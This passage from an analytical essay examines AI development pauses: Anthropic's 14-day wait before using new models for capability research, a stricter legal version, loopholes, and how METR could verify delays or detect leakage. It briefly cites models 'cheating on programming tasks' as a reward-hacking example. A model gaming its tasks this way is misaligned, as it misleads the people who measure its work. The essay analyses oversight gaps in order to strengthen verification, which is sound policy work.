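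But the wait would matter much more if AI development became very fast. If a model could build its successor in 7 days, a 14-day wait would stretch each generation to 21 days and cut the pace by two-thirds. A 60-day wait would cut it by about 90%. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. It also gives researchers time to study the model first. Two weeks may not be long enough for that, since outside reviews of new models have taken from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

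The commitment leaves several gaps. The 14 days begin when training ends, so the quoted promise does not cover an unfinished version that researchers use while training continues. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, so a specialised model that was unusually good at AI research but mediocre at everything else might not count. And if Anthropic would have spent two weeks testing each new model anyway, the commitment formalises that practice without adding any delay.

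Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. His legal version is also stricter in that the new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Whether work is allowed would depend on its effect, not on its purpose as in Anthropic's own promise.

The legal version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which gives developers a reason to take smaller steps. If an agency defined this as a doubling of adjusted compute, a developer could train a series of models, each with 1.9 times the adjusted compute of the last, and never face a waiting period. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had been through a waiting period, so the second step would count as a 3.6-fold increase.

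Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. Based on the table, Anthropic would lose about a week of progress per model by lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 if a new model speeds up research only slightly, which makes competition a weak excuse for refusing. If the model doubles the pace, the loss is more than three weeks. The wait is useful because it slows a company down, but this also puts the company behind its rivals, so a voluntary wait is likely to stay short as long as the rivals do not have one. Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree on one privately.

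Congress could impose a waiting period on all AI developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, could pass an AI bill but may meet resistance from the White House. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than a waiting period, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

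### Safety work that also improves capabilities

Anthropic's exemption is easy to apply to some work. Checking whether a new model lies to its users is safety research, and using the model to design a faster way to train the next one is capability research. The exemption is harder to apply to research on some training methods, which is both.

Suppose a safety team uses a new model to look for a way to stop models from cheating on programming tasks, that is, earning high scores without solving the problems. The team starts on the first day of the wait and finds a method ten days later. The method halves the rate of cheating. It also lets models reach the same programming skill with 30% less training, because they waste less effort learning to cheat.

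Anthropic's promise permits this research because the team was aiming at safety, but Amodei's legal version would probably forbid it because the method enhances future models. If the team had been looking for a faster training method and noticed only afterwards that it reduced cheating, research on the same method would break both rules.

Overlap between alignment and capabilities work is common. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. A model will often also gain more real skill from an environment it cannot cheat in. OpenAI is training its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, which may have the same effect.

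A ban on all research that might improve capabilities would stop much of the safety work the wait is meant to allow time for. A better rule would allow the research but restrict how the developer uses the results. During the wait, the safety team could develop its method and use it to repair existing models, but the developer could not use it to train a more capable model.

The length of the extra delay depends on the head start. Without the exemption, the team would have begun when the wait ended on day 14 and finished on day 24. The developer therefore gains ten days if it can use the method on day 14, and holding the method back until day 24 would remove that gain. Ten days hardly justify the extra rule, but a team could complete several such projects during a 90-day wait.

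If the developer holds back the method and begins its next large run on day 15, it has to train a model without the developer's best protection against cheating, so in this case the run should wait until day 24 too.

Jakub Pachocki's argument for training could stretch the exemption much further. He says the best case for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that need makes a training run safety work, the exemption could cover the most powerful model a company can build. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

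The reasonableness test from the Japanese whaling case would help here. If the stated aim was to find flaws in hospital software, a reviewer could ask whether that required a large new pretraining run or a much smaller amount of extra training in computer security would have been enough.

### Can anyone verify Anthropic's delay?

Developers don't publish their training schedules, so outsiders couldn't check that the run was due to start in November. Anthropic announced the delay on the last day of that month. Large runs also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or faulty software. If this one would have started four weeks late anyway, the decision to delay it added only two of the six weeks. Outsiders also can't tell whether the run has begun by watching Anthropic's data centres.

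Anthropic argues that the delay is still meaningful because of what it did with the time. According to Reuters, Amodei said the delay helped the company move more people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This fairly answers the charge that the delay achieved nothing, since those repairs are useful whatever the original date was, but it doesn't answer the charge that nobody can verify the delay. The number of repairs also comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were or whether fixing them required the run to wait.

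The staff transfers are better evidence. A developer gives up a lot of other work when it reassigns more than 100 technical people, and too many people would know if the transfers had not happened.

METR may be able to check more. In October, Anthropic agreed to let it assess the company's models and safety practices as an embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. What METR could confirm depends on which records it can see:

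- Whether a large pretraining run is in progress. This is the easiest claim to check, from logs of what each group of chips is doing.
- Whether Anthropic had planned to start in November. METR could look for plans written before the decision to delay, but even an authentic plan would not prove that the run would have started on time.
- Whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. Logs could show who used it and how much, but METR would have to read the work itself to judge whether it was really safety research.
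- Whether the next model will be safer because of the delay. Access to records cannot settle this, because nobody can train the same model in November for comparison.

METR's November findings covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, not Anthropic's training schedule. METR's access may also be narrower than "employee-like" suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators everything they promised, because full access is expensive and would expose their intellectual property. An evaluator that sees only the records a company selects can confirm that they are consistent, but not that they are complete.

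Anthropic could make its next delay easier to verify with little effort. Before each quarter, it could give METR a schedule of its large training runs, including their planned dates and compute. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the schedule, a short code calculated from the document that reveals nothing about its contents but changes if anyone alters it. When Anthropic announced a delay, METR could compare the announcement with the schedule and publish the result. A company could still pad its schedule with runs it never meant to start, but METR would notice if scheduled runs repeatedly didn't happen.

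### Shown and possible leakage

No evidence so far shows that any of these pauses leaked. The pauses never covered several activities that might look like leakage, including OpenAI's release of Astra and Anthropic's small-scale research. Critics can reasonably say that the pauses should have covered more, but narrow scope is a different problem from leakage.

The lack of known leakage is weak evidence that there was none, because for most of these pauses nobody outside the company could have found it. The table lists the main ways the pauses could have leaked and the records needed to check whether each happened.

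| Possible leakage | What would show it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI continued reinforcement learning on models that it called experimental and later released | Training logs for the two weeks, compared with later releases |
| OpenAI trained faster after its pauses to make up for them | Training compute in the months before and after, compared with earlier plans |
| Anthropic used new environments with the same risks as the ones it had paused | The contents of the environments it used that summer |
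| Anthropic carried out part of the delayed run as small-scale research | The compute used by each experiment, and whether the next model reuses the results |
| Anthropic's staff used a new model for capability research that they described as safety work | Usage logs and the resulting methods |

Some of these would be lawful and even honest. If OpenAI had classed a model as experimental in July and decided in October to release it, the training it did in between would have fitted the wording of the pause. That training would count as leakage only if it was as risky as the training OpenAI had stopped, because the pause was meant to keep dangerous models contained until the defences were ready.

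The purpose matters just as much when a developer later makes up the lost work. If OpenAI had recovered all of its lost training time by November, its September pause would still have achieved its purpose, provided that the new defences were in place before training resumed. A waiting period meant to slow self-improvement would have failed in the same situation, because it is supposed to limit the speed of progress.
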